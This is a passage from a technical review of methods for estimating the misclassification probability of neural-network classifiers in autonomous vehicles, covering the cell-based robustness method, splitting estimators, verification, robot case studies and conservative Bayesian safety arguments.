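The third step begins by deciding the correct label for each cell. If the data points in a cell all have the same label, that label is taken as correct. If their labels differ, the method cautiously treats the classifier as always wrong in that cell. Most cells contain no data points. A dataset of 10,000 points, for instance, would leave at least 52,500 of the 62,500 cells empty. For an empty cell, the researchers draw random inputs, run the classifier on them and take its majority label as correct.

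This is the weakest part of the method, because it checks the classifier's answers in an empty cell against the most common of those same answers. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer for every input in the cell, the method records no errors. With two classes, the estimated error rate of an empty cell can never exceed 50%. Dong and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. With two classes, this is enough for the correct label to win the vote. With ten classes, a classifier that is right 20% of the time does better than random guessing, but the correct label can still lose. They accept that the assumption fails if there are regions where the classifier performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label inputs from those regions, which would first have to be found.

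Once a cell has a label, the simplest way to estimate λᵢ is to draw n random inputs from it and count the errors:

λᵢ ≈ errors/n, with variance λᵢ(1 − λᵢ)/(n − 1)

The random inputs come from a uniform distribution, on the assumption that inputs so close together differ only by noise. This is doubtful for images, because uniform noise changes each pixel separately and so almost never darkens a whole picture as dusk does. The type of noise can also change the result. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was wrong on 38% of copies with uniform noise of size 0.1 and on 56% with normally distributed noise of the same size.

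The size of the cell has an even larger effect. The same classifier was wrong on only 2.4% of copies with uniform noise of up to 0.03. The distance r limits how large a cell can be, but it does not measure how much real camera images vary. If they vary by much less than r, a test that spreads its inputs evenly over the cell will make the classifier look worse than it is.

### Combining the cells: an example with three

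The fourth step adds up the cells. If the estimates are independent of one another, the mean and variance of the pmi are

E[pmi] = Σ E[Opᵢ] × E[λᵢ]

V[pmi] = Σ (E[λᵢ]² × V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² × V[λᵢ] + V[Opᵢ] × V[λᵢ])

and the upper bound at 97.5% confidence is the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations.

Suppose a classifier's input space has only three cells. An assessor has 1,000 recorded inputs, of which 700 fall in cell A, 250 in B and 50 in C. To keep the arithmetic simple, the assessor uses these shares as the operational profile and gives each share Opᵢ a variance of Opᵢ(1 − Opᵢ)/1,000. The assessor then tests 1,000 random inputs in each cell.

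| Cell | Probability of use | Errors in 1,000 tests | Share of pmi | Share of variance (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0007 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.25 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.05 | 200 | 0.0100 | 2.31 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 | 3.44 |

For cell C, the first variance term is 0.2² × 0.05 × 0.95/1,000, or 1.90 millionths. The second is 0.05² × 0.2 × 0.8/999, or 0.40 millionths, and the third is 0.01 millionths. The total variance is 3.44 millionths, which gives a standard deviation of 0.00185. The pmi is about 1.3%, with an upper bound of 1.7%.

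Cell C accounts for 5% of use and three-quarters of the errors. More than half of the total variance comes from uncertainty about how often C occurs. Unlimited robustness testing in all three cells would therefore lower the bound only to 1.6%, and any further improvement would require more recordings of real use.

The bound covers only random error. If C is twice as common as the recordings suggest, at the expense of A, the pmi is 2.3%, well above the bound. If C contains no labelled data and the classifier is wrong on 80% of its inputs, the majority vote accepts the wrong label and records the 20% it got right as errors. The assessor then gets the same table as above, although the true pmi is 4.3%. A cautious assessor could count an unlabelled cell as always wrong, which would give 5.3%. With tens of thousands of empty cells, the same rule could make the result too pessimistic to be useful.

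The independence assumption can also make the bound too low. When the bumps are 50 cells wide, one recorded input raises the estimated probability of many neighbouring cells. If the estimates for 100 equally important cells rise and fall together, the standard deviation of their sum is ten times what the formula gives. Dong and colleagues made the assumption mainly to keep the mathematics manageable, and expect that a Bayesian treatment could relax it.

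Working with cells lets the assessor see where the errors are. Herd and colleagues object that one overall failure probability hides large differences between conditions, but this is less serious when the assessor also has the λᵢ behind that probability.

### The version for images

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Cells of radius 0.1 divide the range of each number into five parts, which makes 5³⁰⁷², or more than 10²⁰⁰⁰, cells. That is too many to test them all or to estimate from any dataset how often each occurs.

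Both papers therefore estimate the profile on compressed data, using a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network reduces an image to a short list of numbers and a second rebuilds the image from the list. They apply kernel density estimation to these lists, which have 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. Robustness still has to be defined in terms of pixels, so in Dong and colleagues' version the second network turns each compressed point back into an image, and the tests add noise to that image. The rebuilt images keep the main object but blur the background, so the tests may be easier than real use, as the overly clean simulated images were for the weeding robot Oz.

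In the 2021 version, Zhao and colleagues ranked the compressed cells by probability and tested only the most common ones. One option they suggest is to count the untested cells as always wrong. If the tested cells cover 99% of use, this adds one percentage point to the pmi, so an assessor could never claim a pmi below 1%. The other option is to give the untested cells the average error rate of the tested ones, which is optimistic if rare inputs are harder to classify.

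Dong and colleagues instead pick k images at random from the dataset, test the region around each one and take a weighted average:

E[pmi] = Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

V[pmi] = (Σ wᵢλᵢ² / Σ wᵢ − E[pmi]²) / (k − 1)

where the weight wᵢ is the estimated probability of region i in use. This version assumes that the choice of regions is the main source of uncertainty, and ignores errors in the weights and in the individual λᵢ.

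The weighting seems to count the operational profile twice. If the dataset represents use, as the method assumes, common inputs already appear in it more often, and a random selection of k images reflects this without weights. Suppose that common inputs make up 90% of use with an error rate of 1%, and rare ones make up 10% with an error rate of 20%. The true pmi is 2.9%. If each kind fills one cell, the selected images are 90% common with weight 0.9 and 10% rare with weight 0.1, so the weighted average is 1.2%. The plain average, which Dong and colleagues report for comparison, is the better estimate for a dataset that represents use, although the weights would be right for one spread evenly over all possible inputs.

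Uneven weights also cause the variance formula to give too low a value. If 10 of 1,000 regions carry almost all of the weight, the estimate depends on about 10 regions, but the formula still divides by 999.

### Multilevel splitting for rare errors

Counting errors works poorly when a classifier is wrong on one altered copy in a million. For such cases, both papers use an estimator from Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. It is a form of the splitting technique that engineers use in driving simulation, where they need some measure of how close a run is to failure. A classifier supplies one, because it gives every label a score. Let

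s(x) = highest score of any wrong label − score of the correct label

The classifier is wrong when s(x) is zero or more, and a value just below zero is a near miss.

The procedure might start with 10,000 random copies of an image. It keeps the 1,000 with the highest s, and the lowest s among these becomes the first level. A random copy reaches this level with probability 0.1. The program then duplicates the 1,000 survivors until there are 10,000 again and moves each one through many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or falls below the level. This gives 10,000 fresh copies that are all at least as close to an error as the first level. The program repeats the process until the level reaches zero, and multiplies the probabilities:

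Pr(s ≥ 0) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K

Each further factor of ten in rarity adds only one more round, whereas simple counting would need ten times as many samples.

If a region contains no errors, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report the probability of error as zero.

One test of the procedure used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that some inputs violate 172 of 500 properties of this network and that no input violates the other 328. Splitting found violations of the same 172 properties and no others, usually in about 3 seconds per property. Simple counting with 10 billion samples took about 3 minutes and missed 8 of the rarest violations. On a network with about 2 million parameters, splitting also agreed with simple counting and took 5 to 15 minutes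 per estimate. Testing 1,000 images at that speed would take between three and eleven days on one machine.

The random steps can miss a small region of errors if the classifier isn't close to making an error on the inputs around it, and images with more pixels need more steps. Webb and colleagues also advise against relying on the method against a capable attacker, who could exploit errors too rare for random sampling to find.

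### Formal verification

Formal verification, unlike sampling, can prove that a classifier makes no error anywhere in a region. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, say that methods that compute approximate bounds can handle about 10,000 hidden neurons, when networks in practical use had millions. They also doubt that any learned classifier for a real task could be perfect, which rules out arguing that it may be free of faults, an argument that can work for simple safety software.

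Dong and colleagues suggest that a proof could still supply a cautious value for λᵢ. Proven regions are usually smaller than cells, so the assessor would count the rest of the cell as misclassified. This works for inputs with few dimensions but not for images. If a proof covers 90% of a CIFAR-10 cell's radius, it covers 0.9³⁰⁷² of the volume, which is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰, so the cautious value is practically 1. A proof therefore helps with images only if it covers the whole cell.

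Combining proof with sampling can do better. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, first calculate a region that must contain every violation, then use importance sampling to estimate how much of that region violates robustness. If the calculation rules out violations in 99.9% of the inputs, they can sample from only the remaining 0.1%. Webb and colleagues avoided importance sampling because it works poorly in high dimensions.

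Zhao lists 15 papers since 2019 that introduce estimators of local robustness. Their methods include a faster form of splitting, one that uses the network's gradients to guide the search, and two that rotate or shift the image instead of adding noise. Rotations and shifts seem closest to the changes a moving camera produces. In early 2025 Zhao noted that no benchmark existed for comparing such estimators. *PRBench* appeared later that year, but it compares ways of training classifiers, so it doesn't show which estimator is the most accurate.

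### Operational testing and choosing what to label

In ordinary operational testing, people label a random sample of the inputs encountered in use. This method does not require cells, a majority vote or any assumption about noise. Its only serious drawback is that it requires many labels.

Some researchers reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which inputs to label. Dong and colleagues mention two methods, by Li and colleagues in 2019 and by Guerriero and colleagues in 2021, that use information from the classifier to make this choice. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, and that the 5% of inputs on which it has low confidence contain 80% of its errors. An assessor could label 1,000 of the low-confidence inputs and 1,000 of the rest, then weight the two error rates by 5% and 95%. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 4,400 randomly chosen inputs.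 The reduction is modest because the assessor still has to look for errors among the other 95% of inputs.

Testing altered copies can reduce the number of labelled images needed, by an amount that depends on how the errors are spread over the cells. For a classifier with a pmi of 1%, an ordinary test needs about 9,600 labelled images to estimate the pmi to within 20% of its value. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of the inputs in every cell, testing a single cell thoroughly is enough to find the pmi. But if it is wrong throughout 1% of the cells and right everywhere else, altered copies add no information beyond the original image, and both methods need about 9,600 labels.

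The 3/p rule therefore still applies to errors that fill whole cells. If an assessor tests the surroundings of 1,000 randomly chosen images and finds no errors, up to 0.3% of inputs could still fall in cells where the classifier is always wrong. Showing that such cells contain no more than 1 in 10,000 inputs takes about 30,000 labelled images, however many copies of each the assessor tests. Robustness tests can replace much of the labelling needed to measure sensitivity to noise, but not the labelling needed to find unfamiliar objects that the classifier consistently gets wrong. These consistent errors are probably more dangerous for a vehicle than errors caused by noise, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame for this reason is likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next.

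## What the component estimates showed on images, an underwater vehicle and a ground robot

Dong and colleagues tried the cell method on points in a square, on two collections of images and on the cameras of two robots. Many of the results can be checked against the classifier's held-out error, the share of labelled inputs kept out of training that it gets wrong. If the dataset represents use, as the method assumes, the held-out error is itself an estimate of the pmi and should roughly agree with the method's estimate, but in most of the experiments the two are far apart.

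### Three synthetic datasets

The main example is the challenge with red and green points in a square, which Siemens ran as a student competition. Siemens thought an upper bound on the error of 1 in 1,000 or lower could be enough for some safety-related uses.

Dong and colleagues added two synthetic datasets, one with sparse training data and one with dense data. According to the code repository, *The Reliability Assessment Model (RAM) for Deep Learning Classifiers*, the classifiers for all three datasets were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, rather than neural networks. The calculation is quick at this scale, taking about 42 minutes for the 62,500 cells of the Siemens example at 0.04 seconds per cell.

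| | Siemens example | Sparse data | Dense data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.05% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Held-out error | 1.80% | 8.00% | 0.79% |
| Average error over all cells, counted equally | 0.30% | 0.80% | 0.47% |
| Estimated pmi | 0.49% | 0.83% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens example, weighting the cells by the operational profile raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because errors cluster near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common. In the sparse dataset, inputs are spread almost evenly, so the weighting changes the estimate very little.

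The gap between the estimated pmi and the held-out error is harder to accept. If 8% of the points encountered in use are misclassified, the pmi is 8%, however robust the classifier is. Dong and colleagues, however, take the low average over cells as a sign that the classifiers are robust, and describe the pmi as a midpoint between that average and the held-out error.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the estimated pmi and the held-out error. If the pmi in the Siemens example were 0.49%, a test on 500 new points would produce an error rate of 1.8% or more about once in 1,000 tries. If the estimate for the sparse dataset were right, the observed 8% would have a probability of less than 1 in 100,000, even with only 100 test points. So the estimate and the held-out error can't both be right if the data represent actual use. The held-out error is more believable because it compares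 the classifier's answers with real labels.

### How the vote hides errors

The most likely cause is that the method labels empty cells with the classifier's own majority answer. Suppose the true border between red and green runs down the square at x = 0.500, the classifier has put it at 0.518, and all points are equally likely. The classifier is wrong throughout a strip 0.018 wide, so its pmi is 1.8%. With cells 0.004 wide, the strip covers four whole columns of cells and half of a fifth.

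If these cells contain no labelled data, the vote yields the wrong answer in the four whole columns, so it records no errors there. It finds errors only in the fifth column, where half the answers disagree with the other half. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.004, or 0.2%, a ninth of the true value. If the cells were half as wide, the classifier's border would fall exactly between two columns and the estimate would drop to zero.

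In empty cells, the method therefore measures how much of the square lies along the classifier's own border, but the real error depends on how far that border is from the true one. A labelled point helps only in its own cell, which covers 1/62,500 of the square. The labelled points Dong and colleagues show for this example are also the training set, on which the classifier makes almost no mistakes.

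The estimated profile's smoothness could also make the result too low if real inputs are more concentrated along the border than the estimate shows. But this smoothness can hardly explain a tenfold gap in the sparse dataset, where the inputs are spread almost evenly.

Other approaches to the challenge also struggled, and none of the 32 entries could justify a bound that met the target of 1 in 1,000. Siemens checked the estimates of the teams that passed the first round by giving them new unlabelled points to classify. In more than half of the cases, the error on these points was higher than the team's own estimate. Ecosyste.ms' *Siemens Mobility’s AI Dependability Assessment Challenge* describes an entry from RWTH Aachen University with limits of 15.23%, 8.63% and 5.45% for the three challenge datasets, which the team called reliable but not guaranteed. Even the lowest of these is 11 times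 the bound that Dong and colleagues give for their Siemens example, although the classifiers were different.

### The published upper bounds

The method's upper bound uses the standard deviation, so the calculation needs the square root of the variance. The bounds that Dong and colleagues published instead match the mean plus 1.96 times the figure printed as the variance. For the Siemens example,

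0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 = 0.004899

The other two bounds fit the same pattern to within rounding, and the accepted journal manuscript of Dong and colleagues contains the same formula and figures. Taking the square root gives much higher bounds:

| Dataset | Printed variance | Published bound | Bound with the square root | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.000004 | 0.490% | 0.88% | 1.80% |
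| Sparse data | 0.000014 | 0.832% | 1.56% | 8.00% |
| Dense data | 0.000002 | 0.525% | 0.80% | 0.79% |

There are two possible explanations. Either the calculation left out the square root, or the column is mislabelled and really contains standard deviations. The second seems more likely, because the method's variance formula could hardly produce a variance as large as 0.000004. If all 62,500 cells were equally common and the probability of each were uncertain by 100% of its value, this uncertainty would contribute at most

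0.0049 / 62,500 ≈ 0.00000008

which is about a fiftieth of the printed figure. An uneven profile could raise it, but with bumps as wide as the ones used here, no cell can be more than about four times as common as the average. Sampling errors within the cells would add even less.

If the column does contain standard deviations, the published bounds follow the formula, but they are less than 0.4% above the estimates. They are this close because the formula treats tens of thousands of cells as independent and ignores wrong labels. A plain test on held-out points is much less precise. For example, if the 1.8% came from 18 errors in 1,000 points, the upper limit at the same confidence would be 2.8%, nearly six times the published bound. Whichever explanation is right, the bounds for the Siemens example and the sparse dataset are below the held-out error, so an assessor shouldn't rely on them.

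### Handwritten digits and photographs

Dong and colleagues trained a small network with about 200,000 parameters on the MNIST digits and one with 15 million on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained each network normally and then adversarially. For the adversarial training, they replaced all the training images with versions that an attack had altered in ten small steps. They also ran DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer.

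| Network | Held-out error | Estimated pmi | Average smallest change found by DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% | 0.198 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% | 0.514 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% | 0.337 |

For MNIST, the estimated pmi is 50 times lower than the held-out error with normal training and 120 times lower with adversarial training. Much of this gap comes from the weights, which seem to count the operational profile twice. When Dong and colleagues weighted every region equally, the normally trained network's error was above 2.35%, so the weights alone reduced it at least fiftyfold. Most of the tested regions probably also surrounded training images, because 60,000 of the 70,000 digits were used for training.

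The estimate for the normally trained CIFAR-10 network is instead too high, at nearly four times the held-out error of 8.5%. The tests spread their changes evenly over a radius of 0.1, which probably adds far more noise than the held-out photographs contain. If those photographs represent use, the held-out error is the better estimate. Oddly, the adversarially trained network has a lower estimated error with this noise (9.7%) than its held-out error without it (16.3%). The use of training images may explain this too, since the network's error on them was only 0.13%.

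These calculations take much longer than the ones for points in a square. At 6.74 seconds per region, the 25,000 regions tested for each CIFAR-10 network would take about 47 hours.

Some of the very small probabilities are also less informative than they look. Around one test image from each collection, the splitting procedure put the adversarially trained network's chance of error at about 1.9 × 10⁻²². Two different networks and two different images gave this same value, which is almost exactly e⁻⁵⁰, so it is probably the point at which the program stops searching rather than a measured probability. A formal verification tool could not prove any of the four networks free of errors around the same images, although DeepFool found no error within the cell radius for three of the networks.

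### When adversarial training is worth it

Adversarial training nearly doubles the CIFAR-10 network's held-out error but cuts its estimated pmi by more than two-thirds, so the two measures give opposite rankings of the networks' reliability. Which network is better depends on how much noise there is in use.

The error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 allow a rough calculation of the break-even point. If a share s of the inputs in use has noise of up to 0.1 and the rest have none, the ordinary classifier (left) and the adversarially trained one (right) are equally reliable when

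0.051(1 − s) + 0.415s = 0.162(1 − s) + 0.190s

which gives s = 33%. Adversarial training therefore pays off only if more than a third of the inputs are this noisy. A developer needs field recordings to find out whether they are.

### A simulated underwater vehicle

The next case study used a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater robot with eight thrusters and a stereo camera. Its missions were to follow waypoints, inspect objects and return to a docking cage. It recognised objects with YOLOv3, a 2018 neural network that draws a box around each object in an image and names it. Dong and colleagues trained the network in a large simulated pool and ran the missions in a simulated copy of their laboratory's wave tank, so that the network would not memorise one setting.

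Each image consists of 196,608 numbers, which they compressed to 8 in order to estimate the operational profile. They then tested regions of radius 0.06 around randomly chosen images. As with the image collections, adversarial training reduced the estimated pmi. But it also made the detector worse on ordinary test images, as measured by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms:

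| Object | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Floating ball | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Gas canister | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Gas tank | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Oil barrel | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Docking cage | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The docking cage accounts for about half of the fall in the mean. An operator who looked only at the mean, or only at the improved pmi, could miss that the vehicle had become much worse at recognising the cage, which it has to return to.

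### A physical ground robot

Dong and colleagues then used a real robot, a wheeled Jackal, which had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. They trained YOLOv3 both ways on the same images. Here adversarial training did much more damage:

| Sign | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Park | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Cycle | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Cross | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| One-way | 0.99 | 0.52 |
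| Mean | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Half of the fall comes from the one-way sign, while the score for the cross sign barely changed. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make a detector less reliable if it gives up too much ordinary accuracy, and call for training methods that avoid this. They summarise the trade-off as

reliability = generalisability × robustness

where generalisability means how well the model handles new inputs, and robustness how well it handles small changes to them.

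This lets us calculate how much robustness has to improve. If mean average precision stands in for generalisability, adversarial training lowers it from 0.99 to 0.80 on the ground robot, a factor of 0.81. Even if the adversarially trained detector were perfectly robust, it would be more reliable only if the normal one failed on more than 19% of slightly altered versions of images it had got right. For the underwater vehicle the threshold is 7%, which may be why adversarial training looked better there. These thresholds are rough because average precision isn't the probability of being correct, and also depends on false alarms and how the boxes are placed.

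The choice of radius matters here too. If the robot works in good light with a clean camera, the normal detector may fail on far fewer than 19% of the images it processes, even if it does badly on a test that adds strong noise. For a robot like this one, I expect better training images of the one-way sign to help more than extra robustness.

### What the case studies did not test

Dong and colleagues say a robot's detector must classify an object, locate it, detect it in time and track it afterwards. Their estimates cover only classification, and their safety argument applies only to the image in which an object first becomes large enough to count. If the underwater vehicle correctly names a pipe but places it two metres too far away, this counts as a success in the pmi, even if the vehicle then hits the pipe. They leave the other three functions to future work and suggest developing a separate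 reliability measure for each.

Underwater images with more than one labelled object were also removed before the cell radius was estimated, because the method needs a single correct label for each image. Real scenes often contain several objects, and objects may be harder to recognise when one partly hides another.

Another case study comes closer to an independent check. It used CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital, based on 11 measurements and with three possible answers. The method's estimates agreed with those from simple random sampling with 100,000 samples, which supports the sampling procedure. However, both methods probably took the correct answer for an altered case from the original patient. If so, their agreement is not evidence that those answers were right.

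The most useful check would be to compare the estimated pmi with the number of errors a robot later makes in the field. Neither case study does this, although Dong and colleagues planned trials of the underwater vehicle in a real wave tank and the Jackal study used a real robot.

Such a test can be small. Suppose that the estimated pmi is 5% and people label the first sighting of 300 objects during ordinary missions. If the estimate is right, they should find about 15 errors, and the count will almost always be between 8 and 23. If the true pmi is 10%, they have roughly a 90% chance of finding more than 23. A few days of labelling could therefore reveal that an estimate is only half the true value, and the discrepancies in the Siemens example and on MNIST are much larger than that.

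## Turning component evidence into a prior for the whole vehicle

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) starts from an engineering goal ε for the vehicle, such as one dangerous event in 1,000 missions, and a prior confidence θ that the vehicle meets it. A component test instead gives a result such as 97.5% confidence that a classifier mislabels at most 0.5% of images. To derive ε from this result, an assessor has to work out how often a wrong label leads to a dangerous event. The assessor then has to add up the doubts about that calculation to get θ.

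### From a wrong label to an unsafe distance

Dong and colleagues worked out part of this link for their simulated underwater vehicle, which inspects pipes and other equipment (assets). They first listed what a mission requires, such as finding every asset the vehicle was sent to inspect, avoiding collisions, keeping a minimum distance from each asset and returning safely to the docking cage.

The next step was a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A team of experts looks at each flow in a system and asks what would happen if it deviated from the design, using guide words such as "no value", "wrong value" or "too late". One flow in the underwater vehicle runs from the object detector to the software that avoids obstacles and plans the path. A misclassification puts a wrong value into this flow, which can lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance,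 a collision or a failed inspection. The study lists three countermeasures: acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping the maximum safe distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain.

A cause in such a study can have several consequences, and a consequence several causes. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote out separate chains of events, each from one cause to one consequence. The chain from misclassification to an unsafe distance has three intermediate events. They then joined the chains into a fault tree, a diagram with the hazard at the top and basic events, such as a misclassification or a propeller failure, at the bottom. An AND gate means that all the events below it have to happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. For two independent events with probabilities P₁ and P₂,

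AND: P₁ × P₂

OR: 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)

Engineers can use the tree to calculate the probability of the hazard from the probabilities of the basic events. They can also start with a tolerable level of risk and try different ways of dividing it among the basic events. The share given to misclassification becomes the classifier's target. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the tolerable risk on the record of human divers and operators of remote-controlled vehicles, but note that data on human performance may be lacking.

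Only dangerous misclassifications belong in the tree. If the points in the Siemens challenge stand for traffic lights, classifying a red light as green is dangerous, while classifying a green light as red only causes a delay. Dong and colleagues counted both kinds in their estimates for simplicity, but their method can treat them separately.

### From errors per image to hazards per mission

The change of units is easy to get wrong. Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, wanted hourly failure rates for the parts of a self-driving car. One of their sources was a pedestrian detector with an accuracy of 99.16% over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds of video. They calculated

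failure rate = −ln(0.9916) / 267 seconds ≈ 0.11 per hour

This formula treats 99.16% as the probability that the detector makes no errors in the whole 267 seconds. If the detector was wrong in 0.84% of the frames, it made about 900 errors per hour at 30 frames per second, which is about 8,000 times the rate the formula gives.

Neither figure is a hazard rate, because most wrong frames do no harm. Richter and colleagues also analysed the disengagements companies reported in California for 2021. Perception problems caused 1,229 disengagements in 6.59 million kilometres, or one per 5,400 kilometres. Their hourly rates imply an average speed of 20 kilometres per hour, so this is one in about 270 hours. A detector with 900 wrong frames per hour would produce about 240,000 wrong frames in that time. The disengagement and wrong-frame rates come from different systems, so comparing them shows only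 the rough scale of the difference.

How many objects the errors affect depends on how the errors are grouped. Suppose the underwater vehicle takes 40 images of each asset and mislabels 0.5% of all images:

| Pattern of errors | Wrong images needed to cause trouble | Share of assets affected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from image to image | 1 of 40 | 18% |
| Independent from image to image | 20 of 40 | Practically none |
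| All images of an asset wrong, or none | 1 or 20 of 40 | 0.5% |

In practice, errors tend to cluster. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for autonomous systems, cite a tracker that lost 19% of pedestrians over 20 consecutive frames. If misses were independent from frame to frame, even a tracker that missed a pedestrian in half of all frames would detect them in at least four out of 20 frames 99.9% of the time.

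An assessor can limit the share of affected assets without assuming any particular pattern of errors. If 0.5% of all images are labelled wrongly, at most 1% of assets can have wrong labels in half or more of their images, since a larger share would raise the overall error rate above 0.5%. In general, if the vehicle acts on a wrong label only when at least a share s of an asset's images are labelled wrongly, the share of affected assets is at most the error rate per image divided by s. This requires only that every asset contributes about the same number of images.

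Shared causes create the same difficulty when two devices are meant to detect the same danger. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, two cameras each detect 85% of vehicles. If their misses are independent, the pair misses about 2% of vehicles. If both cameras miss the same vehicles, the pair misses 15%, so the developer has to show that the failures are independent before claiming 2%.

The success rate of a safety subsystem needs the same care. Suppose 5% of encounters take place in murky water, where the detector fails on 18% of assets, and the rest in clear water, where it fails on 0.1%. Its overall failure rate is then about 1%. A backup uses the same camera and has the same failure rates. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a joint failure on 1 asset in 10,000. If the two detectors fail independently within each water condition, the true figure is about 1 in 600, because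 nearly all the joint failures happen in murky water.

Engineers therefore have to measure how often the safety subsystem succeeds when the learned component has already failed. They can deliberately feed wrong labels into the vehicle, much as Hereau and colleagues provoked faults in their robot. If the subsystem handles 300 such cases without a failure, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, provided that the artificial errors resemble real ones. The result may not hold after an update because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, changes to the learned component also change the failures that the subsystem has to catch.

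### Why a simple safety subsystem can carry more confidence

For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues expect safety subsystems to be an important source of prior confidence. A subsystem that only has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop can work without machine learning, so engineers can state exactly what it should do and check the program against that statement. They can't do this for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can specify exactly which images show a pedestrian.

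It is therefore reasonable to give a simple subsystem some probability f of having no dangerous faults at all. Let r be the rate at which the learned component makes errors that would be dangerous without the subsystem. If the subsystem is free of faults, it catches all of them. If it has faults, the worst case is that it catches none, and the hazard rate is then r. The chance of a hazard on the next mission is therefore at most

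(1 − f) × r

With f at 90% and r at 1 in 100 missions, this is 1 in 1,000. Unlike multiplying two failure rates, this calculation doesn't assume that the two parts fail independently, because it assumes the worst about a faulty subsystem. In CBI terms, θ comes from the subsystem, and ε is the small remaining rate from causes such as hardware failures. Tests of the learned component limit how dangerous the vehicle can be if the subsystem is faulty.

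Zhao and colleagues (2019) add the condition that the subsystem must be sufficient to avoid accidents. This condition seems easier to meet underwater than on the road. Sonar can keep an underwater vehicle away from any solid object without recognising it. But a car that braked for every object would stop for plastic bags, and stopping on a motorway can cause a crash. A car's subsystem may therefore need to recognise objects as well as detect them, which again requires a learned component.

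### Using neural-network verification as a prior

Before Dong and colleagues developed their method further, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, had proposed a way to connect component evidence with CBI. Evidence from the development of a neural network would first justify a prior confidence θ that its error rate is at most ε. CBI would then combine this with the network's operational record. They divide the error rate into three parts:

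error rate = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error

The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which may still make errors because, for instance, people disagree about the correct label. The approximation error is the additional error of the best network that the chosen architecture allows. The estimation error is the further error that arises because training may not find that network. A better architecture reduces the approximation error, and better training reduces the estimation error.

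Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers of safety-critical networks should aim to reduce both of these errors to zero, and that an assessor could then have some confidence that they had succeeded. They compare this with the argument that simple software may be free of faults. The comparison is weak because engineers can check simple software against a specification, but they usually cannot know how good the best possible network would be. The framework also lacks a way to translate most development activities into a number.

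Formal verification is the only activity for which Zhao and colleagues show how to get a prior. In their example, each input is a point on a line, and every point is equally likely in use. The network has to be right at each tested point, and a verification tool proves that its answer stays the same within a certain distance of that point. The goal ε is the share of the line that the proofs don't cover, so if they cover 95%, ε is 5%. The remaining doubt, 1 − θ, includes the chance that the tool has a bug or that two neighbouring points have different correct labels.

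CBI can't support a claim below ε, so a claim of 1 error in 100 would require proofs that cover more than 99% of use. This may be possible for inputs with few dimensions, but for images the proofs usually cover so little of the input space that the prior would be useless.

Zhao and colleagues also describe a design in which a smaller network, simple enough to verify, takes over whenever the main classifier has low confidence. This can help with difficult inputs, but not when the main classifier gives a wrong label with high confidence, which is likely for unfamiliar objects that it consistently mislabels.

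### Expert judgement and records of similar systems

The engineering goal can come from a fault tree, but θ always involves judgement. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal elicitation, a structured way of turning expert opinion into probabilities. Experts first study the evidence about the system, including its test results, the quality of its development and the record of comparable systems. They then say how surprised they would be by various possible successes and failures. NUREG-1150, a large US study of nuclear reactor risks, used formal elicitation for quantities that tests and analysis could not settle.

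Asking experts which test results would surprise them can reveal an exaggerated θ. If an expert says there is a 97.5% chance that a classifier gets at most 0.5% of inputs wrong, the expert should give no more than about a 4% chance to three or more errors in the first 100 inputs. If three errors would not surprise the expert much, the stated θ is too high. Salako and Muhammad stress that elicitation makes a judgement open to inspection but doesn't produce a single correct value. When experts defend different values of θ, the assessor should repeat the calculation for each.

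Assessors can check such judgements against records of similar systems. For a safety subsystem, Zhao and colleagues would start from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that showed no safety faults in long use. They would then lower it somewhat, because the records may be unreliable and some faults may not have appeared yet. Under Littlewood and Strigini's (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, an assessor relying only on such a record would need 38 successful predecessors to support a θ of 97.5%, and 8 to support 90%.

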